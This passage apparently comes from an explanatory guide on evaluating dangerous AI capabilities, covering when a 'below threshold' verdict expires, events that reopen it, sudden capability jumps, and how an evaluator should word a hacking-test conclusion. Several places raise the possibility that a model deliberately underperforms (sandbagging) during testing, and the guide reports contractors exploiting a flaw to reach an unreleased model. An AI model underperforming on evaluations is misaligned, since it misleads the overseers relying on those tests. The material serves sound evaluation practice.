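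|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 10 hours | 12 months | Within 10 months |
| 8 hours | 16 hours | About 4 months | Within 2 months |
| 11 hours | 22 hours | Already past | Now |

The same formula gives the score at which a developer should act. A developer that tests every six months and needs two months to respond has to allow for eight months of gains. It should therefore act on any measured horizon above about 6.3 hours, which is less than a third of the dangerous level. If the current gap might be a factor of four, the threshold falls to about 3.1 hours. An evaluator who has no idea how large the gap is can't calculate a margin and should give a verdict of "undetermined".

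Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a full new assessment in either of two cases. The first was that its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved as much as they would with a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The second was that six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted those six months on the calendar because it had no better way to measure the improvements.

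Davidson and colleagues estimate that one good technique could have a larger effect than the fourfold increase, so six months may be too long if such a technique appears early. Clubic reports in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* that Anthropic now commits to a risk report covering all its models every three to six months.

Testing a newer model can extend the verdict on an older one. If Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 with the best elicitation of November 2026, Mythos 5 probably is too, provided the newer model is at least as good at everything relevant. The developer then doesn't have to repeat every expert trial on every model still in use.

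### Events that should reopen a verdict

Some events should reopen a verdict before its end date:

- Somebody succeeds at a task that the verdict implies is out of reach.
- A new tool, training method or price cut uses up the safety margin.
- The actor gains more access, for example because the developer offers fine-tuning or somebody steals the weights.
- Somebody finds a fault in the tests, the scoring or the safeguards.
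- New evidence suggests that the model was holding back.
- The developer changes the wording of the threshold.

A new version of the model needs its own verdict, although the old evidence may still be useful.

Anthropic had two such events in 2026. Clubic reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from very low to low but not negligible after it found that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on its contractor platforms. The discovery did not change what anyone believed the models could do. Anthropic also inferred that it was more likely to have other undiscovered problems of the same kind.

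In the second case, contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, a model that was not public, and the key gave them access for about two weeks. During that time, any claim that depended on outsiders being unable to reach the model would have been false, even though nobody had learned anything new about its capability.

### When no warning comes first

The expiry calculation assumes that performance improves smoothly, which may be wrong. Mowshowitz expects that eventually some model will make a sudden leap, or somebody will find a way round the weaknesses that hold current models back, and doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch this in advance. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic likewise acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, which limits its misalignment assessment.

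In hacking, for example, the success rate on the Zero Energy range went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, although Sol's results on other hacking tests gave some warning. Tracking easier tasks and partial progress therefore makes a surprise less likely, but it can't guarantee a warning. If a model lacks only one essential skill, such as judging which of its ideas will work, its overall results may stay poor until it acquires that skill.

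Three precautions help when no warning comes. A developer can make the margin at least as large as the biggest jump it has seen between successive models. It can test before wide internal use as well as before release, and release the model to a small group first. It can also turn on the next level of protections while the verdict is still "below", as Anthropic did with its biology filters for Mythos 5. This last precaution is the most reliable because it doesn't require anyone to notice the jump in time, but it also has the biggest drawback, since filters block legitimate researchers too.

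If a model is below the threshold only because it lacks a skill that a user could supply, it may become dangerous without any jump in its own capability. A team with one gifted scientist might need only the speed and breadth that Mythos 5.2 already has. The CB-2 threshold concerns whether the model can replace such a scientist, so a verdict of "below" doesn't show how much the model helps a team that already has one.

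### The invented evaluator's conclusion

The invented evaluator now has to write up its 300 failed runs. The left column gives an overstated conclusion, and the right column gives the conclusion the evidence supports.

| Overstated | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| The model has no dangerous hacking capability. | The model failed all 300 runs on our ten hacking tasks. We have not determined whether it could carry out serious attacks on company networks. |
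| Its success rate is below 1%. | In our set-up, its average success rate on tasks like these is below 26%, with 95% confidence. We count each task only once, because repeated runs may fail for the same reason. |
| A small group with $10,000 of computing could not use it to break into a company. | We reach no verdict on such a group. Our runs ended at 2 million tokens and our software stopped any command after ten minutes, and the group would face neither limit. |
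| Three months of safe use confirm this. | Nobody has reported an attack during three months of limited release. We don't know how many people tried, so this hardly changes our view. |
| The model needs no further protections. | We recommend treating the model as over the threshold until we have repaired the software and repeated the tests. |

The evaluator should declare its assumptions next to the conclusion, and say which of them it has checked:

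- The ten tasks are a fair sample of the attacks in question. Nobody has checked this, or whether a person with ordinary training could do them.
- The scoring would have recognised a success.
- The helpful-only version is as good at hacking as the released one.
- The model was trying. The evaluator did no fine-tuning that might have revealed otherwise.

A better test could support a firmer verdict. Suppose the evaluator removes the ten-minute limit, confirms that the new set-up works on easier tasks, and tests runs of 2 million, 20 million and 100 million tokens. To allow for six months of improvements, it assumes that the group can make twice as many attempts as $10,000 buys today. Showing that the group is more likely to fail than to succeed would then take about 4,322 short runs, 433 medium ones and 87 long ones, with no successes, and would cost about $260,000 in total. The runs have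 to be nearly independent, so the evaluator would also need far more than ten tasks, and building them may cost more than the computing.

If the model succeeded in 20 of the 87 long runs, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate was at least 15%. At a 15% success rate, even the ten long runs the group can afford today would give the group about an 80% chance of breaking into at least one network like those in the test. The verdict would be that the model has reached the threshold for this group.

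If every run failed, and the evaluator had good reasons to believe its assumptions, it could write:

> We judge that this version of the model will stay below the threshold for the next six months for a group of three people with ordinary training in network security, three months to work and $10,000 of computing. Even with its help, they would be more likely to fail than to succeed in breaking into even one company network of the kind we tested. This holds if they remove the model's refusals, but not if they can fine-tune it or obtain its weights. We assume that our tasks resemble real networks, that the model did not deliberately underperform in our tests, and that better methods will at most double what the group can do for its money. We will reopen this verdict if any of these assumptions proves wrong.
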